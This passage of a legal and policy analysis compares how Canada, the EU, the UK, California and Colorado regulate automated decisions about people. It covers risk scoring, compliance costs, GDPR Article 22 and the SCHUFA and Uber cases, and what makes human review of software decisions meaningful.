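A defender of the scoring system can reply that a department must publish its answers and that, from Level II upwards, an outside expert reviews the automated system. An official who claimed 60 points for nonexistent safeguards would risk embarrassment, and the Secretariat may ask for documents.

Publication works best against false claims that outsiders can check. If a department falsely says it consulted disability organisations, those organisations can contradict it. Publication works less well for enforcing the rule on unknown answers, because a published form would show which option the department selected but might not show that it was guessing. Outsiders also cannot tell from the form how often the software is wrong.

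The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* confirms that peer review is required only from Level II, so a department that wrongly scores a project at Level I can avoid the expert who might have noticed the error. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives a machine-learning system for employment insurance a raw score of 30 under an earlier questionnaire. That put the system at Level I, where the department did not have to notify clients or have a peer reviewer check the score. Nothing in these figures suggests that the department scored it wrongly.

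Reviewers at Level II and above may come from a university, another government body or a hired company. The 2023 text required a review of the system but did not mention the score. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that reviewers also examine the impact assessment and its supporting documents. It also proposed ending the option of publishing a description in an academic journal instead of using such a reviewer, because a journal was unlikely to check everything the directive covers.

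Reviewers also need a standard to apply. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told a parliamentary committee that people were looking for the standard they had to meet and that nobody had developed it, according to openparliament.ca. Without a standard, a reviewer can say that a department tested for bias but has no agreed basis for calling the result too poor.

The conflict of interest is strongest at the threshold between Levels II and III. The official responsible for the program also completes the assessment, and a Level III result means paying officers and asking the head of the department for approval. Publication and peer review make manipulation riskier for that official, but neither lets an outsider change the score. Reviewing every project that scores within a few points of a threshold would be a modest addition and would cover the cases where the official has the most incentive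 to manipulate the score.

The questionnaire has changed repeatedly. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the government team in charge calls it a work in progress. It had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions in late 2024, and 65 and 41 a year later. Revisions let the government correct bad questions but make scores from different years hard to compare.

### The AI Act's list of uses

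The AI Act sorts systems mainly by what people use them for. It prohibits a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. High-risk systems must meet the full set of duties, including risk management and human oversight. For some others, such as chatbots, the main duty is to tell users that they are dealing with AI. Most AI systems fall outside these groups and have few specific duties under the Act.

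A system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, certain regulated products that need an outside safety check. It is also high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III, a list covering eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Credit scoring is on the list, so the online lender can tell that its system is high-risk without calculating a risk score.

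A system in one of the eight listed areas is exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the decision. To qualify, it must also perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already completed, detect departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing a person's assessment, or do preparatory work. A system that profiles people never qualifies, so the loan score is not exempt. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, and must document its reasons and register the system.

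The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights studied how this works through interviews and focus groups in areas such as asylum, employment and public benefits (FRA (2025)). FRA warned that organisations could use the exemption as a loophole if they interpreted it too broadly. Software that only handles files can still affect people's rights if its results are inaccurate. For example, if a program that sorts documents attaches a payslip to the wrong applicant, the officer may refuse a benefit because of somebody else's income. FRA did its fieldwork in 2024, before any high-risk duties applied, so it has evidence of how people understood the law but not of how many used the exemption.

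The list arguably does not track risk, because it omits some serious decisions. It includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not in motor insurance. It also generally excludes software that rejects a family's application to rent a flat, unless the software works as a credit score, although losing a home can be worse than losing a small loan. Sometimes coverage depends more on who uses the software than on what it decides. Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, points out that the entry on public assistance covers tools used by public authorities or on their behalf. A charity that uses the same software to choose which households receive aid may therefore fall outside it. Errors in aid allocation can be large. Nowak cites a machine-learning program in Togo that missed 53% of the households it was supposed to reach.

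The Act's definition of AI leaves another gap because it generally excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people. Robodebt's income averaging was simple arithmetic, so an identical European scheme might avoid the high-risk duties. Canada's directive covers even simple software if it replaces or assists judgement. It excludes routine calculations and rules taken directly from legislation, but Robodebt's averaging was not a rule in the legislation, and it replaced an assessment of what people had actually earned.

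The list can also be too broad. A lender that uses AI to offer a €200 instalment plan has a high-risk system, even if a refused customer could easily pay in cash.

One advantage of the list is that a company can read it before designing a system, without answering 106 questions. Competitors whose systems have the same purpose face broadly the same duties, and a deployer cannot change its system's classification by earning one more mitigation point. The European Commission can add uses that create risks comparable to those already listed, although this takes time. The list also avoids an awkward feature of the Canadian formula, which lets a department's safeguards reduce the safeguards it must provide.

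Neither method measures harm directly. The list uses a system's purpose as a sign of its risk, and the questionnaire relies on a department's own description. Casovan suggested combining the two in a matrix of contexts and a standard risk assessment, according to openparliament.ca. For example, a law could require a human decision for every refusal of a basic benefit and use a score to set the remaining duties. This would stop a low data score from offsetting a severe effect on people. Somebody would still have to update the list and check the scores, so the combination would cost more to run than either method alone.

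### Predicted costs

Almost every published cost figure for these duties is a forecast. The best-known one for the AI Act comes from a 2021 study that Renda, Arroyo, Fanni and colleagues prepared for the European Commission. They assumed an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop and estimated how much staff time each proposed requirement would take. The total was about €29,300 per high-risk system, or 17% of the development cost, and about €7,800 of it was for human oversight. This assumes a firm that does none of the required work already. A firm that already documents and tests its software would pay only for the additional work.

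The Commission's proposal, published the same year, gave a much lower figure of €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The Commission estimated that deployers would spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

At €40 an hour, that annual sum pays for 125 to 200 hours of work, less than an hour each working day. This might be enough to monitor a system's overall results, but it is far too little for a person to decide many individual cases. In the earlier example, loan officers needed 500 hours, at a cost of €20,000, to decide 1,500 borderline applications.

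Mueller (2021), of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, predicted that the proposed AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. Laurer, Renda and Yeung replied the same year that this misread the underlying study. The study's estimate of a 17% extra cost applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5% to 15% of AI systems, and only to firms that did none of the required work already. If 10% of AI spending goes to high-risk systems, a 17% extra cost on those systems equals 1.7% of all AI spending.

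Mueller also estimated that a small firm with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system. Nearly all of this was for a quality management system, the internal procedures a provider uses to ensure compliance. The 2021 study estimated that these procedures would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,400 a year to maintain. A firm that already had them, or sold several AI systems, would pay much less per system, so the €400,000 estimate is more plausible for a new firm with a single product.

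California's forecasts show how much the estimated cost of compliance depends on which businesses are covered. In 2024, the state's privacy agency estimated that a package of draft rules would cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year. The package included cybersecurity audits as well as risk assessments and duties on automated decisions. The agency then narrowed the draft, and its staff predicted that the changes would cut the first-year cost of the part on automated decisions from $834 million to $143 million and exempt about 90% of the businesses originally covered. Most of the predicted saving therefore came from exempting businesses, not from making compliance cheaper for the rest. People affected by the exempted systems lost the protection, and the savings estimate did not include a value for that loss.

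Some costs arise even for organisations that change nothing. In its draft assessment of guidance on automated decisions, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) counts familiarisation, the staff time needed to read and understand new guidance (ICO, 2026). The ICO also found that organisations were inconsistent in how they provided meaningful human involvement, which makes any average cost misleading. An organisation that already reviews decisions properly faces little cost beyond the reading time, while one whose reviewers approve everything may need to hire people.

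### Measured costs

Measured costs are much harder to find, mainly because few of the duties have applied for long. The December 2027 deadlines in the EU and California are still a year away. Canada has the longest record, but its departments usually include spending on assessments in a larger software budget, and the published forms list risks and safeguards, not the hours spent.

Janßen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022) studied the effects of a broader set of rules, the GDPR, on apps in Google's store. They found that after it took effect in 2018, about a third of the available apps left the market and the number of new ones fell by half. This suggests that rules can do far more harm than the cost of paperwork, because customers also lose services that nobody launches. But the GDPR introduced many duties at once, and most of the affected apps did not make important decisions about people.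 The study does not measure the cost of an impact assessment or a human review, or what people gained when apps that misused their data left the market.

Forecasts of compliance costs can be too high or too low. A business that opposes a rule has a reason to report high costs, while an agency that wants to adopt it has a reason to assume low ones. Costs may also fall as companies learn and suppliers sell standard tools, or rise if a court interprets a duty more strictly than the agency expected. A regulator could resolve much of this uncertainty by asking a sample of deployers to record the hours they spend on each assessment, the number of decisions people review, and any service they delay or withdraw because of the rule. It needs these figures to judge whether a less restrictive alternative would have saved much.

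### Relief for small firms

Many costs are nearly the same for a large deployer and a small one. If human oversight costs €8,000 a year, it adds €0.16 per decision for a deployer that makes 50,000 decisions a year, but €16 for one that makes 500. A uniform duty can therefore favour large companies even if the regulator does not intend it.

The AI Act provides smaller companies with cheaper procedures more than with exemptions. Small and medium-sized companies can use simplified technical documentation and have priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where they test systems under an authority's supervision. They also face lower maximum fines. The smallest firms can use a simpler quality management system. A small lender that scores applicants with AI still has a high-risk system.

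California's privacy law applies to businesses above certain thresholds for revenue or the amount of personal data they handle, so it does not cover many small firms. Canada's questionnaire makes no allowance for small departments.

A firm's size is a poor measure of the harm it can do. A company with 15 employees can sell hiring software that screens a million applicants, and a wrongful rejection harms each of them as much as if the seller were large. Simpler forms and free guidance reduce the burden on small firms without removing the protection. If a regulator wants to exempt small firms entirely, the number of people affected and the severity of the decision are better criteria than the number of employees.

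### Retreats in the EU and Colorado

Legislators in several places have reduced or postponed duties before anyone could measure their cost. The EU did so with the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The European Commission had proposed it in November 2025, partly because the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready.

The regulation delayed the main duties for the uses in Annex III by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. It extended some of the relief for small firms to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger. The Commission had also wanted to stop requiring providers to register systems they considered exempt from the high-risk category. The Parliament and the Council kept this requirement, which gives authorities a way to find providers that exempt themselves too readily.

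The Commission predicted that its wider package of digital reforms, which covers many laws besides the AI Act, would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The delay saves roughly €6,700 to €10,700 for a deployer that would have spent €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. It only postpones the cost of setting up procedures, which a firm that prepared for the original date has already paid. People subject to these systems go without the Act's protection for longer, though the GDPR still applies.

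The delay was easier to justify than a permanent exemption would have been. Companies that must meet a duty without knowing the standard may spend money on the wrong measures. But this justification depends on the standards being ready by the new date, and a second delay for the same reason would be much harder to defend.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 went further, requiring developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and housing. Deployers had to complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from several duties, including the assessments, if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data. People could appeal against an adverse decision and ask for human review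 where this was technically feasible.

In August 2025, after technology companies and the governor had criticised the law as too burdensome, legislators postponed it from February to June 2026. In May 2026, before it took effect, they replaced it with a narrower law, Senate Bill 26-189, which is due to apply from 1 January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and the annual impact assessments but keeps notices, explanations of adverse decisions and a right to seek human review.

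Colorado kept human control and dropped recurring assessment. This is cheaper for deployers, who pay for a review only when somebody asks for one. But under the new law, they no longer have a general duty to look every year for patterns that don't show up in individual complaints.

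## What counts as human control in law?

Colorado's new law keeps a right to seek human review of automated decisions. A law can also put people in control by banning decisions made by software alone, reserving the final decision for a person, or requiring developers to build systems that a person can supervise.

| Legal design | Main examples | When a person acts |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on solely automated decisions, with exceptions | GDPR, Article 22 | Before the decision, unless an exception applies |
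| Human final decision | Platform Work Directive, Article 10; Canada's Levels III and IV | Before the decision |
| Right to a review afterwards | UK data protection law; Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | After the decision, if somebody asks |
| Duty to design systems that people can supervise | AI Act, Article 14 | While the system is running |

Several of these rules can apply to the same decision. When a food delivery platform suspends a courier in Italy, for example, it has to comply with the GDPR and both articles of the Platform Work Directive. If its software counts as AI, the AI Act's rule will also apply from December 2027.

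### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) read this right as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody objects.

As an exception, a deployer may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the deployer must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards. If the decision is based on sensitive data, such as health data, the deployer also needs explicit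 consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

The online lender would probably rely on the contract exception, but whether full automation is necessary for a loan is debatable. The lender could pay loan officers to decide, as banks did for decades. It could argue that nobody can answer thousands of applicants within seconds without software, but it chose to promise that speed. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the article so that the exception could apply even if a person could have made the decision. Consent is a weak alternative because the GDPR requires people to give it freely, and an applicant who has no other way to get the loan has little choice.

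### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

The word "solely" seems to let companies easily avoid the ban by having one calculate a score and another make the decision, so that neither takes an automated decision on its own. The Court of Justice dealt with this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA ruling.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that predicts how likely people are to repay. A bank refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held about her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went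 to court.

The CJEU held that Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The judges interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. SCHUFA's calculation was automated, and according to the German court that referred the case, a bank refused the loan in almost all cases if the score was too low. The score therefore played a determining role, which made it a decision in itself.

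The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand that SCHUFA explain the logic behind her score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

As a result, the credit agency itself needs an exception. The contract exception fits poorly, because the applicant wants a contract with the bank, not the agency. German law had a rule on credit scores, but the referring court doubted that it was sufficient, partly because it covered how scores are used, not how they are created. The Court of Justice left it to the German court to decide whether the rule was sufficient.

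The ruling does not specify how heavily a bank has to rely on a score. One bank might refuse 980 of 1,000 applicants with low scores, while another reads the payslips of 1,000 such applicants and lends to 400. The score probably determines the outcome at the first bank but not at the second. However, a 98% refusal rate does not prove that nobody thought about the cases, so a court would also need to know what the bank's employees looked at.

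It is also uncertain how far the reasoning extends to a lender that calculates its own score and has an employee approve it. The judges stressed the risk of a gap in legal protection when three parties are involved. When only the applicant and the lender are involved, the applicant can demand the explanation from the lender, which knows its own method. But the lender would still, in substance, be making automated decisions if its employee approved whatever the software recommended.

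### The Uber fine

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, partly for breaking the Article 22 ban. The case concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022 and started with complaints from 171 French drivers, which the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, took to the French regulator. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

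The Dutch authority found that Uber's software had temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customer ratings were too low. If a driver's ratings stayed low, the software could deactivate the account permanently. *Automated decisions* (2026), a summary by the French regulator CNIL, attributes the finding to the "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. It says Uber has since stopped the violations.

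Uber rejects the decision. The company said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also called the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

That figure covers one year and one reason for deactivation. It excludes, for example, drivers whom the software suspended for suspected detours to inflate fares. The authority has not published the total number of drivers affected (Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*), so nobody outside the case can calculate a fine per driver. The size of the fine reflects the size of the company. The legal maximum is 4% of worldwide turnover, which for Uber was about €44.5 billion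 in 2025. That put the maximum at about €1.78 billion, and the fine is a little under half of that.

Uber has appealed, and the European Data Protection Board reported in October 2026 that no court had made a final decision. Because the authority found no human involvement, the case may not settle how much involvement is enough. A court would have to consider that question if Uber showed that employees had looked at some of the deactivations. Uber says its current policies include human review and let drivers dispute suspensions (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*).

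### What makes human intervention meaningful?

A deployer has a strong reason to argue that its employees intervene meaningfully. If they do, the decision is not solely automated, so the deployer needs no exception and does not have to offer human intervention afterwards. EU data protection authorities have therefore warned in joint guidelines that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement.

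The Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has turned this warning into practical criteria. Its consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) groups them under people, technology, process and governance.

The draft's criteria for reviewers include whether they can consider facts that the software ignores. For instance, if a warehouse system flags an employee for arriving late, a reviewer may know that the employee had a dentist's appointment. Reviewers also need to understand roughly how the software reaches its results and should be able to make the decision without it. If one person cannot master both the subject and the software, a team can share the work.

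The criteria on technology cover how a screen can influence a reviewer. A red risk score can suggest guilt before the reviewer has read anything, and a score of 0.5 means little if nobody explains what it is based on. The regulator suggests asking reviewers to decide some cases before they see the software's result. A deployer can also mix randomly chosen people into the cases the software flags, so that reviewers cannot assume every file is suspicious.

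The regulator assesses the review process by looking at when the reviewer acts, how many cases they have to handle and whether they can overrule the software in practice. It sets no minimum review time, because the time needed depends on the decision. Warning signs include daily targets and a manager who can see that an alert concerns the wrong employee but has never learned how to correct it in the system.

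Governance includes training, testing and responsibility for the outcome. The deployer can count how often reviewers disagree with the software, as a starting point for further investigation. It can also insert deliberately wrong results to see whether reviewers notice. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites an Austrian ruling that deployers must train and instruct reviewers not to adopt the software's results uncritically.

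According to the draft, adding a human reviewer has drawbacks. Reviewers have their own biases, and some distrust software even when it is more accurate than they are. Close monitoring can also make reviewers reluctant to disagree openly with the software.

The regulator published its final guidance in July 2025 under the same four headings. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the guidance explains how to organise human intervention but does not define when an outcome counts as a decision or when it affects someone substantially. The guidance is not binding, and the regulator described the draft as a tool rather than a checklist. A court could therefore accept a process that ignores some of the criteria or reject one that appears to follow them all.

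### The UK replaces the ban

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but in February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Deployers assessing this must consider how far the decision depends on profiling. The Act puts into law a standard that EU authorities had developed in guidelines.

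The larger change is that most solely automated decisions no longer need a special exception. A British lender can let software refuse loans without obtaining explicit consent or showing that this is necessary for a contract, although it still needs an ordinary legal basis for using the data. It must tell applicants about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old rules still largely apply to decisions that use sensitive data. An insurer that wanted software alone to reject customers because of their medical records would need their explicit consent. Without it, the decision would have to be necessary for a contract or based on law, and also be justified by a substantial public interest.

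Supporters of the change can argue that the old exceptions were uncertain and discouraged useful services. Few customers would want to wait for an employee to approve a decision in their favour, and the safeguards let those who lose out ask for human intervention. But under the EU rule, a lender has to justify full automation before using it, whereas in the UK an applicant has to challenge the result. The two rules give the same protection only if people know their rights and use them.

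The UK government can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that define which kinds of human involvement are meaningful. Regulations could give companies clearer rules than a court case would, and sooner. They could also let a government that wants more automation count a quick human approval as meaningful involvement.

### A human final decision

The European Union's Platform Work Directive is stricter about the decisions that most threaten a worker's income. Under Article 10, a human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any equally detrimental decision. Consent does not create an exception. The rule also covers temporary suspensions, so a platform could not rely on Uber's argument that its suspensions were usually brief.

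The rule can be inconvenient when a platform needs to act quickly to protect people. If somebody steals a courier's login at three in the morning and starts collecting customers' orders, the platform has good reason to block the account immediately. The directive contains no express exception for emergencies, so the platform needs someone available at night. Covering every hour of the year takes 8,760 hours of work, or about five and a half full-time jobs at 1,600 hours each. A large platform could give this task to its existing night staff, but a small one might have to hire people.

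The directive does not define what it means for a person to take a decision. It requires the people who oversee automated systems to have competence, authority to override the system and protection from dismissal, but it does not expressly extend these conditions to every employee who approves a suspension. A platform could therefore protect its designated overseers while leaving suspensions to an unprotected call centre employee. A sensible interpretation would treat that employee as an overseer too, since a person without the authority to refuse a suspension does not really decide it. National laws could make this explicit, and most member states still have to write theirs.

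California's SB 947, which the governor signed in September 2026, prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. Like Article 22, the law is limited by the word "solely", so an employer may argue that a manager's signature is enough to comply.

The state's legislators had tried to address this problem in an earlier bill, SB 7, which the governor vetoed in October 2025. The bill would have required an employer that relied primarily on software to have a human reviewer examine the result and gather other relevant information, such as personnel files, managers' evaluations or witness interviews. A court can enforce a duty to gather information more easily than a duty to think, because it can ask to see what the reviewer collected. But gathering information takes more time, and in a simple case there may be nothing useful to find.

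### A right to review afterwards

Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive covers decisions that an automated system takes or supports. A courier can therefore ask for a review even if an employee made the decision with the software's help. The GDPR's right to human intervention is narrower, because it applies only when a decision is solely automated.

The courier can demand an explanation and talk to a contact person who has the necessary competence, training and authority. For serious decisions, such as suspensions and refusals to pay, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the courier asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to send a precise, substantiated reply in writing.

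A platform must correct an unlawful decision within two weeks of adopting it, but it has two weeks from receiving a request to answer it, so the correction deadline can pass before the worker gets an answer. If a courier complains ten days after a suspension, for example, the answer may come on day 24, ten days after that deadline. The directive does not require the platform to restore the account in the meantime. Article 11 also does not apply to workers who count as business users under an EU law on online marketplaces, which could affect some self-employed people.

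Anyone who wants to contest a decision first needs to understand it. The Dutch regulator has drafted separate guidelines on explaining automated decisions. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, an explanation is meant to let people check whether the data are correct and lawful and then use their other rights. For example, a courier who is told "Your deliveries on 4 and 5 May took twice as long as usual" can reply that their bicycle had broken down, but would not know to say this if told only "Your account showed unusual activity".

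Even a well-explained decision stays in place if nobody complains. If a quarter of the delivery platform's estimated 112 wrongly suspended couriers asked for a review and the reviewers cleared all of them, 84 would still have an unjustified suspension on their record.

### The AI Act and systems that people can supervise

Article 14 of the AI Act covers an earlier stage, the design of the system. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them, including through suitable screens and controls. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which deployers use it. The provider can build these measures into the system or specify what the deployer has to do.

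As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop it safely

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have checked it separately. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

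Article 26 separately requires deployers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The two articles depend on each other. A well-trained loan officer cannot question a score if the screen does not show what the score is based on, and seeing that information is no use if the officer is not allowed to change the result.

This approach covers decision support, because a hiring tool can be high-risk even if a recruiter always makes the final choice. But Article 14 requires only that people be able to intervene, not that anyone examine a particular case, and the AI Act gives rejected applicants no general right to human review. Article 86 lets people affected by certain high-risk systems ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision, which may help them use rights under other laws. A lender could satisfy Article 14 with an employee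 who monitors refusal rates and can switch the system off, but still be required by the GDPR to offer applicants a review.

### A checklist for human control

None of these laws contains a complete test of human control, but their requirements overlap. Together with the Dutch criteria, they suggest five questions to ask about any reviewer.

| Element | Question | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Can the reviewer see and understand the relevant facts, including facts the software did not use? | Dutch criteria; AI Act, Article 14 |
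| Time | Is there enough time to examine a difficult case? | Dutch criteria |
| Authority | Can the reviewer change the result in practice? | Platform Work Directive, Article 10; AI Act, Article 26 |
| Independence | Can the reviewer disagree without pressure or punishment? | Platform Work Directive, Article 10; Dutch criteria |
| Accountability | Does the deployer record the reasons, check the reviews and answer for the outcome? | GDPR, Article 5; Dutch criteria |

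Human review must pass all five questions on the checklist. For example, a reviewer who has an hour per case but no authority to change anything does not control the decision. Canada's scoring formula differs because it allows a low score in one area to offset a high one in another.

Holding reviewers accountable can conflict with their independence. Public employment offices in Poland used an algorithm to sort job seekers between 2014 and 2019. Advisers could formally override it, but excessive workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation often stopped them, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens adds that advisers were told in their handbook that the system recorded every change. In the pilot study, a trainer warned staff that the ministry would check their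 corrections and that they would have to explain themselves.

Keeping records was reasonable, since a public office should know why an adviser changed someone's category. But advisers had to explain their decision only when they disagreed with the algorithm, which put pressure on them to agree. A deployer can reduce this pressure by asking for a short reason in both cases and checking a random sample of each.

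### A reviewer with 30 seconds per case

Suppose the delivery platform gives an employee 30 seconds to decide whether to suspend each courier. The screen shows a red label reading "probable account sharing", a score of 0.91 and two buttons. Reading the label and score takes ten seconds. The courier's delivery times and messages are on other screens, and reading them would take another four minutes.

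The employee has access to the information but no time to use it, so the process fails on both points. The employee can formally reject the recommendation, but this requires a written explanation that takes two minutes, while confirming takes one click. With 30 seconds per case, the employee cannot use that authority in practice. If the platform also ranks its employees by the number of cases they finish, each rejection counts against them, which undermines their independence.

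The records would not help much either. The platform must give each suspended courier a written statement of reasons, but an employee with 20 seconds left can only copy the software's reasons. A sample of these statements would probably reveal the problem, though, because they would all sound alike.

Under the GDPR, a regulator would have good grounds to treat these suspensions as solely automated. A British regulator could reach the same conclusion, but the suspensions could still be lawful if the platform provided the required safeguards. Under the Platform Work Directive, the platform would argue that a human being took each decision because an employee clicked the button. If a court accepted this argument, the rule would have little effect.

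The platform could not easily defend the time limit by pointing to costs. It suspends 60 couriers a month, so reviewing each suspension for 30 seconds takes half an hour in total, while five minutes each would take five hours. At €40 an hour, the longer reviews would add €180 a month for a platform with 6,000 couriers. The lender has a much stronger financial incentive to shorten reviews. Its loan officers spend 20 minutes on each of 1,500 borderline applications, and cutting this to 30 seconds would reduce the work from 500 hours to 12.5 and save €19,500.

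Thirty seconds is sometimes enough for a review. An employee can spot a misplaced comma in someone's income almost immediately. An average of 30 seconds can also include much longer reviews of difficult cases. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each of nine simple cases and three and a half minutes on a difficult tenth averages 30 seconds. A regulator should therefore look at how review times vary and whether reviewers may take longer when they need to. If every review takes between 25 and 30 seconds, time pressure is probably determining how carefully reviewers look.

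### Decision support before the final decision

All five questions apply once a case has reached a reviewer. Software often has the most influence before then, when it selects which cases a person will see.

For example, a company might receive 500 applications for a job and use software to rank them. A recruiter carefully reads the top 20, interviews six people and hires one. The recruiter may have plenty of time, information and authority, but nobody has considered the other 480 applicants. Those applicants could argue that software alone rejected them, and the SCHUFA ruling supports that argument because their low rank settled the outcome. The company could reply that the recruiter was free to read more applications, and a rejected applicant would struggle to prove that the recruiter never did.

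Article 22 is harder to apply when software selects people for an investigation. Selection is not a penalty, but the person selected may have to produce documents or wait longer for money, even if the investigator finds nothing wrong. A biased selection places these burdens on some groups more than others. In April 2024, the Dutch government asked the data protection regulator how Article 22 applies to software that selects tax returns and benefit applications (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten*, 2024).

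The Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, has reported three concerns that the regulator raised about its selection tools. It was unclear whether the authority could show that its criteria were objective and lawful. The authority did not examine regularly and in a structured way whether the tools might discriminate. And people did not always intervene meaningfully after a selection, or the authority could not yet prove that they did. The last two concerns are connected, because an official who sees only the selected returns cannot tell whether the software unfairly passes over everyone else.

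Software can also influence a decision without determining it. An insurer might combine a fraud score with four other factors, with no single factor determining the outcome of almost every case. The SCHUFA reasoning would then be difficult to apply to the score, even if an error in the score changed the result for thousands of customers.

The Platform Work Directive deals with this better than the GDPR, because it gives workers explanations and reviews for decisions that software only supports. But it requires a human decision only for suspensions and similarly serious measures, so a platform may still let software distribute shifts and set pay. A courier who gradually receives fewer shifts could lose as much income as one suspended for a week, even if no single decision is clearly serious enough to require a person.

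Employers can close part of the gap by adding randomly chosen cases to those that software selects. If the recruiter also read 20 of the 480 lower-ranked applications and found three people worth interviewing, that would suggest the software had hidden about 72 such candidates. The estimate would be rough because the sample is small, but without it the recruiter would have no reason to suspect that any were missing.

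## Do people correct wrong automated decisions?

A right to human review helps people only if reviewers notice wrong results and change them. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argued that lawmakers had taken this for granted. Reviewers correct some errors, miss many others and add some of their own. How well they do depends on what they know, how much work a correction takes and what happens to them if they disagree with the software.

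### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents on how governments may use algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement. He found little evidence that any of these approaches works. Most research suggested that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. An algorithm's advice can make people's predictions more accurate, but when people depart from that advice, they usually make the result worse.

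Part of the problem is that agencies often adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to find the software's mistakes. Judging whether an existing prediction is wrong can be harder than making one.

Green also thinks that ineffective review does harm, because it makes a bad system look safe. An agency can adopt software it would not trust to decide alone, and blame an employee when something goes wrong. For example, police in Detroit arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The investigators made an avoidable mistake, but they had not chosen the system. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

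Green does not want to remove people from these decisions. He proposes that agencies produce evidence before they rely on human oversight:

1. The agency explains in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all. Some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, would be banned.
2. It considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Well-tested software could make decisions that need little discretion. People should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable.
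3. If people and software are to decide together, the agency shows by experiment that the combination improves decisions. It tests laypeople first, then the staff who would use the system.
4. The public or an elected body approves or rejects the plan, and the agency monitors the results after adoption.

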